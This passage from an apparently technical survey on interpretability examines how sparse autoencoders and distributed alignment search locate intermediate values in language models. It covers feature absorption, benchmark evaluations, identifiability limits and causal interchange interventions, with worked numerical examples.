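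Absorption could hide the first step of the Eiffel Tower question even if the model computes that step and uses the result. Suppose an SAE has a unit for "located in Paris" that is active on the Louvre, Notre-Dame and many other landmarks. The Eiffel Tower is always in Paris and common enough in text to have its own unit, so that unit may add the Paris direction as well. The Paris unit would then be zero at "Tower", and a researcher might conclude that the model never found the city. Deleting the Paris unit would change nothing, which would seem to confirm the conclusion. If the researcher switched on a Rome unit instead, the Eiffel Tower unit would still add the Paris direction, and the activation would represent both cities. Deleting the Eiffel Tower unit would remove Paris, but also the identity of the monument.

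Chanin and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to change the model's answer by turning off the unit for a word's true first letter and turning on the unit for a different letter. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce that pattern, but they didn't test whether it was the cause.

### Composite units and the choice of sparsity

SAEs can also merge features that have no logical connection. A red triangle needs two active units if colour and shape are separate, but only one if the dictionary has a unit for red triangles. With ten colours and ten shapes, separate units take up 20 places in the dictionary and combined units take up 100, which a large dictionary has room for. In the Eiffel Tower case, a unit for "Paris, in a French text" would make it impossible to replace the city without also changing the language.

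Bussmann and others had earlier looked for composites by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a unit for Einstein into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A measure that takes less compute finds each unit's highest cosine similarity with any other unit, then averages these values over the dictionary. A high average suggests that many units share components. But features can also overlap in the model itself, as "December" and "Christmas" did in Prieto and colleagues' network, so a lower average doesn't always mean that the dictionary matches the model's features better.

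The amount of merging depends on the sparsity level, which researchers must choose without knowing how many features are active. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case, in which an SAE with unlimited units could reconstruct everything with one active unit per token but would explain nothing. *HiPACE* (2026) analyzes a milder case, in which the general unit is already active and a specific feature adds a component of strength $\alpha$ at right angles to it. Activating another unit adds $\lambda$ to the loss and removes $\alpha^2$ of squared error, so it lowers the loss only if $\lambda < \alpha^2$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, representing a component weaker than about 0.32 would raise the loss.

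Chanin and colleagues compared SAEs at different sparsity levels, looking at units that detect a word's first letter. At a low L0, these units were usually right when active but missed many words, while at a high L0 they caught most words but gave many false alarms. The best average F1 came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. No single SAE was best for every letter, because rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 and other letters at higher ones.

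### SAEBench

For years, researchers judged a new SAE mainly by how well it reconstructed activations at a given L0, but an SAE with many absorbed and composite units can still do well on that test. SAEBench adds seven other measures. The first has a language model describe each unit and then predict where it will be active. The second tests whether a single unit can detect a labelled concept, and the third measures absorption. The fourth tests whether deleting units can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without removing its other knowledge. The fifth starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a cue for profession, deletes the units for gender, and checks whether the classifier then identifies profession more accurately. The sixth tests whether deleting the units for one class leaves the other classes unaffected. The seventh, RAVEL, tests whether an edit to one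 attribute of an entity leaves its other attributes unchanged.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that good reconstruction did not reliably predict scores on the other tests. Larger dictionaries reconstructed better and had units that were easier to describe, but in most designs they also had more absorption and separated concepts less well. An L0 of 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise, but scores on two of the separation tests were better above 400, perhaps because allowing fewer active units forces several concepts into one unit.

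The Matryoshka SAE was the only design that mostly got better at separating concepts as it grew. It scored best on five of the eight measures at an L0 between 40 and 200. This advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like spelling and profession too weakly for the tests to work.

### Four repairs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, has to reconstruct each activation several times from growing portions of its dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues used the first 2,048 units, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536, and added up the errors:

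$$\sum_m \|h - \hat h_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat h_m$ uses only the first $m$ units. Suppose the "starts with S" unit is among the first 2,048 and the "short" unit comes later. If the general unit is silent on "short", the smallest portion misses both $f_1$ and $f_2$, for a squared error of 2. If it is active, the error is 1. The hole now has a price. At an L0 of 40, absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and each letter needed one unit on average instead of three.

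The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the BatchTopK SAE (70% of variance explained, against 72%), because its early units have to stay general where specialised ones would fit better. It also took about 50% longer to train. Its nested loss doesn't prevent all merging. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that units within one portion can still be redundant or combine several features. They retrained such an SAE seven times, each time carrying over only the units that mattered most to the model's predictions. The last two selections had 197 units in common, and SAEs built around these scored better on several SAEBench metrics.

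C²R keeps the ordinary dictionary and adds a penalty that compares activity across a batch. For each unit $i$, it finds the unit $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and charges

$$\rho_{ij}^2 \left(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_j\|\right),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity (or zero if that is negative) and $\|Z_i\|$ is the length of the vector of unit $i$'s readings over the batch. Take five activations, four with only the general feature and one with both, all at strength 1. The ordinary penalty adds up the readings and gets 6 for separate units and 5.41 for absorbed ones, so it favours absorption. The lengths add up to $\sqrt5 + 1 = 3.24$ for separate units and $2 + \sqrt2 = 3.41$ for absorbed ones, so the preference is reversed.

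In this batch, the lengths counteract the takeover only once the specific unit has taken over more than a third of the general feature. Jin and colleagues found that the corresponding condition held in 88.1% of 4,555 real pairs. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ also pushes directions towards right angles, and it exempts pairs already at right angles from the penalty. Because of this factor, C²R directly penalises the similarity that researchers use to measure composite units, so its low score on that measure is weak evidence of better separation.

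Averaged over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 100, absorption was 0.191 for BatchTopK, 0.066 for C²R and 0.036 for Matryoshka. C²R kept the model's predictions slightly closer to the original than the other two did. On Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka also had less absorption than C²R (0.035 against 0.041), although Jin and colleagues write that C²R has the lowest absorption in models with eight billion parameters. C²R did have the lowest in their results for Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK had very little.

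The other two repairs store the relations between units explicitly. In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao, Nhat and colleagues assign each specific unit to a parent and allow it to be active only when the parent is. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", the "short" unit can't be active unless the "starts with S" unit is too. This rule protects only the pairs in the tree, and even a very weak activation of the parent satisfies it. In one of their SAEs, a unit for expressions of time was active whenever a unit for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was, but only faintly. Cao, Nhat and colleagues therefore also train each level of the tree to reconstruct the activation together with the levels above it, which pushes a parent's direction towards its children's meaning. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed better. However, they have many dead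 units, which are hardly ever active because inactive parents block them.

A tree allows only one parent per unit. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an adaptive graph SAE, in which a unit can have no parents, one or several. One of its units responds to mentions of an appellant in a lawsuit and has three parents, which respond to appellate language, forms of the word "appeal" and the parties to a case. Of the units with parents, 23.6% had more than one.

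Once the graph is known, absorption can be undone by algebra. If a child's direction $d_c$ contains $\delta$ times its parent's direction $d_p$, and $r = d_c - \delta d_p$ is what remains, then

$$z_c d_c + z_p d_p = z_c r + (z_p + \delta z_c) d_p.$$

For the fully absorbed "short", $z_p = 0$ and $\delta = z_c = 1$, so the parent's reading goes from 0 back to 1 and the child keeps only $f_2$. One such update on a finished SAE cut absorption from 42.1% to 28.1% and left the explained variance almost unchanged. The full method is the most elaborate of the four because it alternates between rebuilding the graph and retraining the dictionary. Its results also depend on several thresholds for what counts as a parent.

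In the table, the Matryoshka figures come from Bussmann and colleagues, the C²R figures from Jin and colleagues, and the other two rows from Shen and colleagues, who tested both designs on Gemma-2-2B.

| Repair | Absorption, before and after | Reconstruction, before and after | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.49 → 0.05 | 72% → 70% of variance | About 50% more training time |
| C²R | 0.19 → 0.07 | 0.962 → 0.963 (match to the model's predictions) | Slightly slower training |
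| Tree | 0.51 → 0.05 | 66.8% → 66.3% of variance | Many dead units |
| Adaptive graph | 0.51 → 0.09 | 66.8% → 67.0% of variance | Repeated rebuilding of the graph |

Sparsity levels and training texts differ between rows, so comparisons are safest within a row. Sparsity also differed within the Tree SAE's row, where its L0 was about 41 and its baseline's was 50. Shen and colleagues also tested a Matryoshka SAE, which reduced absorption to 0.13 and explained 68.0% of the variance, more than the standard SAE. The drop in reconstruction quality that Bussmann and colleagues found is therefore small and doesn't appear in every setting.

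A low absorption score doesn't guarantee sensible relations between units. Shen and colleagues tested whether parent-child pairs held up on new text, whether the child added information beyond the parent, and whether a language model judged the pair sensible. Only 19% of the Tree SAE's pairs met all three criteria, compared with 70% of the adaptive graph SAE's. Cao and colleagues, using their own test, had found that Tree SAEs recover far more genuine pairs than earlier designs, so the results depend heavily on how a genuine pair is defined.

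All of these absorption scores come from tests on first letters, where spelling gives the right answer for every word. To find where a unit for Paris fails to activate when it should, a researcher would need a labelled list of landmarks and a probe for their cities. The researcher would then have to name the intermediate value in advance, which an SAE was supposed to make unnecessary.

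## Do the separated features belong to the model or to the method?

Suppose an SAE has a Paris feature, a unit that is active on the Louvre, Notre-Dame and the Eiffel Tower, with no gaps from absorption. A second dictionary could reconstruct the same activations just as well without such a unit. Reconstruction quality would not show which dictionary matches the directions that later layers read, so a researcher could not use it to decide whether the Paris feature belongs to the model.

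### Why unmixing needs assumptions

A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together leave only one answer, apart from the order and scale of the parts. Many mixtures are not identifiable. Suppose two hidden properties vary independently, each following a bell curve of the same width, and a researcher sees only the resulting points in a plane, which form a round cloud. Rotating the axes by any angle gives two new coordinates that are also independent and bell-shaped, so no amount of data can reveal the original pair. Locatello and colleagues proved more generally in 2019 that, without assumptions about the data and the method, unlabelled data is not guaranteed to yield the underlying factors.

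SAEs assume sparsity, meaning that each property is zero most of the time. With two such properties, the points form a cross instead of a round cloud, and the arms of the cross show the original axes. This works only if each property often occurs without the other.

Reconstruction alone is a much weaker guide. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dictionary with more units than there are features can reach zero error in many ways, some of which recover none of the features. For example, suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and four units point along (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and their opposites. These units reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, but none of them points along a feature. A sparsity penalty would reject this dictionary, because the first feature alone activates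 two units with a total activation of 1.41, while a single unit pointing along that feature would need an activation of only 1. But the same penalty also rewards absorption, so the dictionary it favors can also be wrong.

Training may also get stuck before it reaches the best dictionary. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features and two units, where only the more active unit may respond. The first unit responds equally to both features and outputs (0.5, 0.5). The second is dead, meaning that it never activates, so training doesn't change it. Each feature then has a squared error of 0.5, for a total of 1, although a perfect solution exists. Changing only the decoder can't reduce this error, and neither can changing only the first unit's encoder. Such a point is called a spurious minimum. Tang and colleagues proved that one exists for every division of the features among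 units that an encoder can produce and that assigns several features to at least one unit.

The proof doesn't show how often training ends up at these points. It also relies on an approximation for very sparse data, in which an activation contains about one feature or fewer on average. Still, there is some practical support, as the final loss was lower when Tang and colleagues restarted dead units during training on Llama 3.1 8B.

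### Tests with known features

With artificial data, researchers can compare a dictionary with the features that produced the activations. Tang and colleagues placed 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, made each active 1% of the time and trained dictionaries of 16,000 units. They counted a feature as recovered if some unit had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered about 84%. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, and the similarity between each feature and its best-matching unit averaged 0.21 and 0.24. The best match among 16,000 random directions would be about 0.15.

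Recovery fell as more features were packed into the same 768 dimensions. ReLU SAEs recovered 85.5% of 1,000 features, 58.1% of 1,100 and 30.6% of 1,200 (1.30, 1.43 and 1.56 features per dimension). Tang and colleagues had trained these SAEs with feature anchoring, which pulls some units towards known feature directions, here 100 of them. Without anchoring, recovery was zero at every level. The percentages appear to include the 100 supplied features, since recovery at 1,400 features was 8.6%, or 120 features, only 20 more than were supplied. The cutoff for recovery must have been lower than 0.95. With 1,000 features, the average best match was only 0.29, so 85.5% of features could not have passed a cutoff above about 0.34.

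In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a much more crowded test, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and 20 features active on average. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8.

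In a more realistic version, some features were active about 6% of the time and others only three times in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The most common 8% of features accounted for just over half of all activity, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features. It could easily miss an intermediate value that occurs in few texts.

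| | Tang and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 1,000 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 | 3,200 in 100 |
| Active at once, on average | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Recovered by TopK | 84.9% | 99.9% | 43% |
| Recovered by BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| Recovered by Matryoshka | 83.7% | Almost none | 7–9% |
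| Recovered by JumpReLU | 0% | Almost none | 7–9% |

Crowding probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. If features overlap at random, 10 active features in 768 dimensions typically cause a false reading of about 0.11 on an inactive one. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the false reading is about 0.45, close to half the strength of a real feature. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, even 100 active features would cause false readings of only about 0.21. Crowding may therefore make the second test harder than a real model, but its features are independent of one another, which makes it easier. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, Korznikov and colleagues again found that TopK did best. At an L0 of 100, its average best match was 0.83, while the other three designs reached at most 0.50 and still explained 84–89% of the variance.

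### Dictionaries that start random and stay random

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores could at least distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They trained SAEs with 73,728 units on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, they froze the decoder directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In the second, they froze the encoder, so random directions determined which texts activated each unit. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder directions change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

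The results below are for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160. Probing here means predicting a labelled concept from a single unit, and the RAVEL score measures causal editing.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

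The best restricted version scored 0.87 on interpretability (how well a unit's description predicts its activity), and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

The near-ties come partly from comparing trained SAEs with the best restricted version on each measure, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. Trained SAEs were still significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on reconstruction.

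The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that start. So although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature almost certainly lies outside every unit's range, a unit can still point partly towards it. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 to such a feature, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With the decoder fully frozen, it was about 0.55. These scores suggest that the learned part of each direction matters for editing.

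Results from the other layers are hard to interpret. The editing score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often other attributes stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained ones, so the test can't show whether some dictionaries are better than others at that layer.

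Still, the criticism of the metrics holds. An SAE with a frozen decoder has random directions, yet a single unit from it predicts concepts almost as well as one from a fully trained SAE. Its encoder is still trained, and with more than 70,000 units to choose from, some will match a labelled concept by chance. The editing test also trains a mask to select which units to exchange, so a good result may come more from the selection than from the individual units. So for an inference step, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that any one unit carries the intermediate value in the way the model does. The synthetic tests are a more direct criticism of SAEs themselves, since most designs missed features that were known to be present.

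### Units that seem to detect reasoning

Even a unit with a consistent pattern of activity can get the wrong label. Several groups have looked for "reasoning features" by contrastive selection, which compares a unit's activity on two sets of texts. If a unit is much more active on written reasoning than on ordinary text, they take it to represent reasoning. But written reasoning also contains more words such as "wait" and "let", so a unit that only detects those words would pass the same test.

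In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect such units. In their model, an activation on reasoning text is the sum of a fixed cue, such as a recurring word, and a component that varies with how the reasoning is expressed. Suppose the cue has strength 1 along one direction, and the variable component has the same average energy spread over 100 directions, so that its typical size is about 0.1 in each. With the right dictionary and a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.6$, the best code reduces every reading by 0.3 and sets any reading smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7, but less than 0.3% of the variable component's energy remains. Because this is a simplified case with a fixed dictionary, it shows how a bias toward fixed cues could arise, but not how strong the bias is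 in practice.

Their experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they kept the 100 units with the highest Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between a unit's average activity on the two sets of texts divided by the pooled standard deviation. For each of these units, they then took a few of the words or phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted them into ordinary text. This made between 45% and 90% of the selected units significantly more active.

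That range includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$, and each unit was classified by the most successful of several insertion methods. The share with large effects ($d$ of at least 0.8) was 23–66% in the 14 main combinations. Many units therefore respond strongly to a few words, but the upper figure of 90% overstates how many do.

For units that passed this test, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to generate a hypothesis about what each one detected and write two kinds of counterexample. The first kind was text without reasoning, meant to activate the unit to more than half its highest level on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that kept the meaning but was meant to reduce the unit's activity to below 5% of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 units tested met the researchers' criteria for a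 genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

This standard is demanding, since a search with ten rounds may find exceptions even for a useful unit. It is unclear how many units for simpler concepts would meet it. Ma and colleagues also note that information about reasoning could be spread over many units. The result doesn't rule out units for particular intermediate values either, since a unit for Paris should respond to Paris whether or not the text contains reasoning. It does show that a large difference in a unit's response between two sets of texts is not enough to label the unit, because the sets usually differ in more than one way.

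### What the training objective imposes

Some properties of a dictionary follow from the training objective, regardless of what the model does. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under the standard loss with a sparsity penalty. One condition is that, for any pair of units whose decoder directions are separated by an angle $\theta$, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range that the second unit's activity covers while the first unit is off. Activity here means the deviation from the unit's average, scaled so that its lowest value is −1.

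For two independent, sparse features, the range is wide and the condition allows any angle. But suppose the first unit detects dogs and the second detects labradors. Whenever the dog unit is off, the labrador unit is off too, so its range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so both units have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate dog and labrador units that are both active on labradors, even if the model has exactly those two features. Splitting and absorption both avoid the conflict by making the units mutually exclusive.

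Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of units. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code instead of the English web text it was trained on. The lack of nested units on the training data is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 lacks nested features.

The objective can also split one variable into two units. Sun and others found pairs of units in Gemma 2 that pointed in opposite directions and were active on 10–50% of tokens. The pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative activations. Dorrell later proved that, for data along a single line, the best code uses one unit if the variable is at its lowest value more than half the time, and two opposite units otherwise. A researcher who found such a pair might report two features where the model has one.

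These conditions apply to an idealised problem in which each activation has the best possible code. A real encoder may produce a worse code, and designs such as TopK use a different sparsity rule.

### No natural size

Dorrell's analysis suggests that making a dictionary larger would not eventually lead it to settle on the right list of features. The training objective penalizes one unit aimed straight at an activation less than two units at an angle to it, so an SAE with unlimited units has an optimal dictionary with one unit for every activation in the data. The only exceptions are activations that lie along the same ray from the decoder's bias, which can share a unit, and those close enough to the bias to need none.

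Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope on trained SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A canonical set of units would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units don't break down into smaller ones. They transferred units between dictionaries of different sizes and found that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, missing information that larger ones captured. They also applied the same kind of second SAE that split the Einstein unit, and found that units in larger dictionaries often break down into combinations of units from smaller ones, so many are not atomic. They recommend either looking for canonical units by other methods or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

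### When two units count as the same feature

Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points, or seeds, learn different features. How much they differ depends on what counts as a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three definitions. Two units can match by writing similar directions, by being active on the same inputs, or by having similar effects on the model's output when removed.

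Similarity in direction and similarity in activity can disagree completely. Two units can write the same direction but never be active together, for example if one is active only on weekday texts and the other only on weekend texts. Units that are always active together may also write directions at right angles. The third definition, similarity in effects, depends on both properties. If the later layers acted as a fixed linear map, it would equal the similarity in activity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after they pass through that map. Later layers can also turn two directions at right angles into the same effect on the output, so a researcher who matches units by direction alone could miss two units that play the same part in an inference step.

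Matching units one to one is also a problem when one dictionary uses several units where the other uses one. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which finds the way to move a quantity from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Here the quantity is energy. A unit's energy is its average squared activation, and each unit starts with its share of its dictionary's total. The penalty for moving energy between two units is larger the less their activity overlaps. Suppose one dictionary has a punctuation unit, and the other splits it into a comma unit with 70% of the energy and a period unit with 30%. If these were the only units, the comma unit would receive 70% of the punctuation unit's energy and the period unit would receive 30%. A search for the single closest match would report only the comma unit.

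The result need not be symmetric. In two small dictionaries for TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, two units both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, the plan moved 98.75% of the first unit's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second unit's total. The second unit apparently covers most of what the first does and much else. These percentages depend on the texts, the measure of similarity and a smoothing setting, and they don't show that the units have the same effect on the model.

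Suvorikova and colleagues also compared dictionaries trained from different seeds on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. Units that together held half of the energy accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement between dictionaries, while units that together held only a tenth accounted for 28–40%. The dictionaries therefore differ disproportionately in their weak or rarely active units, which fits the synthetic tests, where SAEs mostly found the frequent features.

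Comparing seeds can thus help a researcher decide which units to trust, but a unit that recurs across seeds may still be distorted by the method. If the training objective favors absorbing "starts with S" into a unit for "short", it does so in every run, so several runs could produce a "starts with S" unit that fails to fire on "short". A unit that appears in only one run may still match a real feature, because dictionaries with too few units may pick up different real features in different runs.

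## Can a step be located by saying in advance what to look for?

An SAE produces thousands of unlabelled units, and researchers then have to work out which of them, if any, holds the city in the Eiffel Tower question. They can instead start by writing down the steps they suspect the model takes, then search its activations for a part that behaves like each intermediate value. This search has a clear test of success, because changing the right part should change the model's answer as the suspected steps predict. But it can find only values that someone thought of, and a flexible enough search will also find values that the model never computes.

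### Swapping a variable

The suspected steps for the Eiffel Tower question form a small algorithm with three variables: the landmark, the city and the river. The city depends on the landmark, and the river depends on the city. Suppose a researcher runs this algorithm on the Eiffel Tower (the base input) but sets the city to Rome, the value it takes for the Colosseum (the source input). The algorithm then returns the Tiber.

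The researcher then makes the same swap in the model, which is called an interchange intervention. While the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, the researcher replaces part of one activation with the value it has on the Colosseum prompt. If the model answers "the Tiber", the algorithm predicted correctly. An algorithm that predicts correctly for all such swaps is a causal abstraction of the model, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the model's answers both with and without intervention.

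Few algorithms match a real model perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{P\leftarrow P(s)}(b) = A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big].$$

Here $D$ is a set of base and source pairs $(b,s)$, $N$ is the model, $P$ is the part of the activation, $A$ is the algorithm and $V$ is the variable. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

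The result depends on which pairs the researcher includes. A swap that replaced everything about the landmark would also produce "the Tiber". To distinguish the city from the landmark, the test needs prompts where the two swaps lead to different predictions. If the prompt asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is, swapping only the city should leave the answer unchanged, while swapping the whole landmark should change it. Researchers also usually keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that its mistakes don't count against the algorithm. A high IIA is therefore evidence of how the model reaches right answers, but provides little evidence about its errors.

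### Distributed alignment search

Early interchange interventions swapped whole neurons or layers, which works poorly if the city occupies many neurons that also hold other things. In 2023, Geiger and others introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions instead. It learns a matrix $R$ with $k$ rows, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and computes

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

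This is the same as rotating both activations so that the $k$ directions become the first $k$ axes, exchanging the first $k$ numbers, and rotating back.

Take activations with two numbers and a single direction, $R = (0.6, 0.8)$. The base activation is (1, 2) and the source activation is (3, −1). Along $R$, the base reads 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 and the source reads 1.0. The swap therefore has to lower the base's reading by 1.2, which gives

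$$(1, 2) - 1.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.28, 1.04).$$

The new activation has a component of 1.0 along $R$, the same as the source. Its component along (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to $R$, is still 0.4, the same as the base.

Training starts from a random $R$. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies the output that the swap should produce. DAS makes the swap, runs the rest of the model and measures the probability the model gives that output. It then adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to raise this probability, keeping the model's weights fixed. Researchers choose the layer, the token and the number of directions, and usually repeat the search for many combinations.

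Unlike a probe, DAS is trained to change the model's output, so it directly tests whether the model uses the information it locates. But this training may also lead DAS to find a way of changing the output that the model doesn't normally use.

### A sum on the way to February

DAS can help researchers find an intermediate value that they would not have expected from the question. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" For offsets of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Engels and colleagues found that models arrange months in a circle, so Llama might move six places around that circle from August.

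Feucht and colleagues used DAS to look for the starting month, the offset and the answer at the last token of the prompt. Eight directions out of 4,096 were enough for months. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the offset had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and swapping the answer worked almost every time. This MLP therefore seems to combine the starting month and the offset.

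The researchers swapped activations between tasks to find out what the model computes before it answers. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month for 14 minus 12. This worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. It gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers after the swap. So the model first computes an ordinary sum and only later converts it to a month.

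These swaps are stronger evidence than a high IIA on one task. Feucht and colleagues had trained DAS separately on months and on sums, so the training never rewarded swaps between the two. They also found no sign that the model uses the circle in the addition. A probe could find the circle at the token for the starting month, but at the last token it could do so reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

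The method also helped explain some mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When the researchers moved the intermediate result from wrongly answered questions into a sum, the model produced the correct total in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but made an error when converting the total to a month.

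### Changing one attribute of a city

A successful swap shows that the model uses a value, but not that the swap left everything else unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for checking this, and SAEBench later included it. *RAVEL* covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

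In the main example, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source text is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping in Tokyo's continent should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". After the same swap, "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The Isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged, and the overall score is the average of the two.

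Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. When it looked for the continent, swapping the directions it found also changed the timezone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty whenever a swap changes an attribute that should stay the same. They compared the methods on Llama-2-7B, at the last token of each entity's name, and tested them on entities or prompts that they had held out from training:

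| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE units | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A swap that did nothing would score about 50, half the maximum, as in SAEBench's version of the test, so the SAE units did worse than no edit. The comparison puts the SAE at a disadvantage, though, because it was an early design with 16,384 units and the researchers selected its units with a classifier, while DAS trained directly on the effects of swaps. But even multi-task DAS fell far short of a clean separation.

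The methods separated language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. So the swap that would be most useful in the Eiffel Tower case, changing the country without changing the language, failed. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the model stores them together. But every method searched only one activation at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search over several tokens or layers would do better.

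The layer also mattered. With multi-task DAS, the Isolation score for the country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A researcher who looked only at early layers would have concluded that the country was more entangled than it is in later layers.

### DAS, neurons and SAE units on equal terms

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer comparison. It selects neurons and SAE units the same way, by training a mask on the effects of swaps, and it uses large public SAEs. The benchmark covers the attributes of cities as well as variables that a model might compute while answering a question.

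One such variable is the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. A model asked for the colour of a brown box may first find that "brown" is the fourth option and then look up that option's letter, D. In a second question, the right option is the second one and the options are lettered W, X, Y and Z. If a researcher copies the position from the second question into the first, the model should answer "B", the letter of the first question's second option. If the researcher copies the letter instead, it should answer "X". Because the predicted answers differ, the researcher can separate the two variables.

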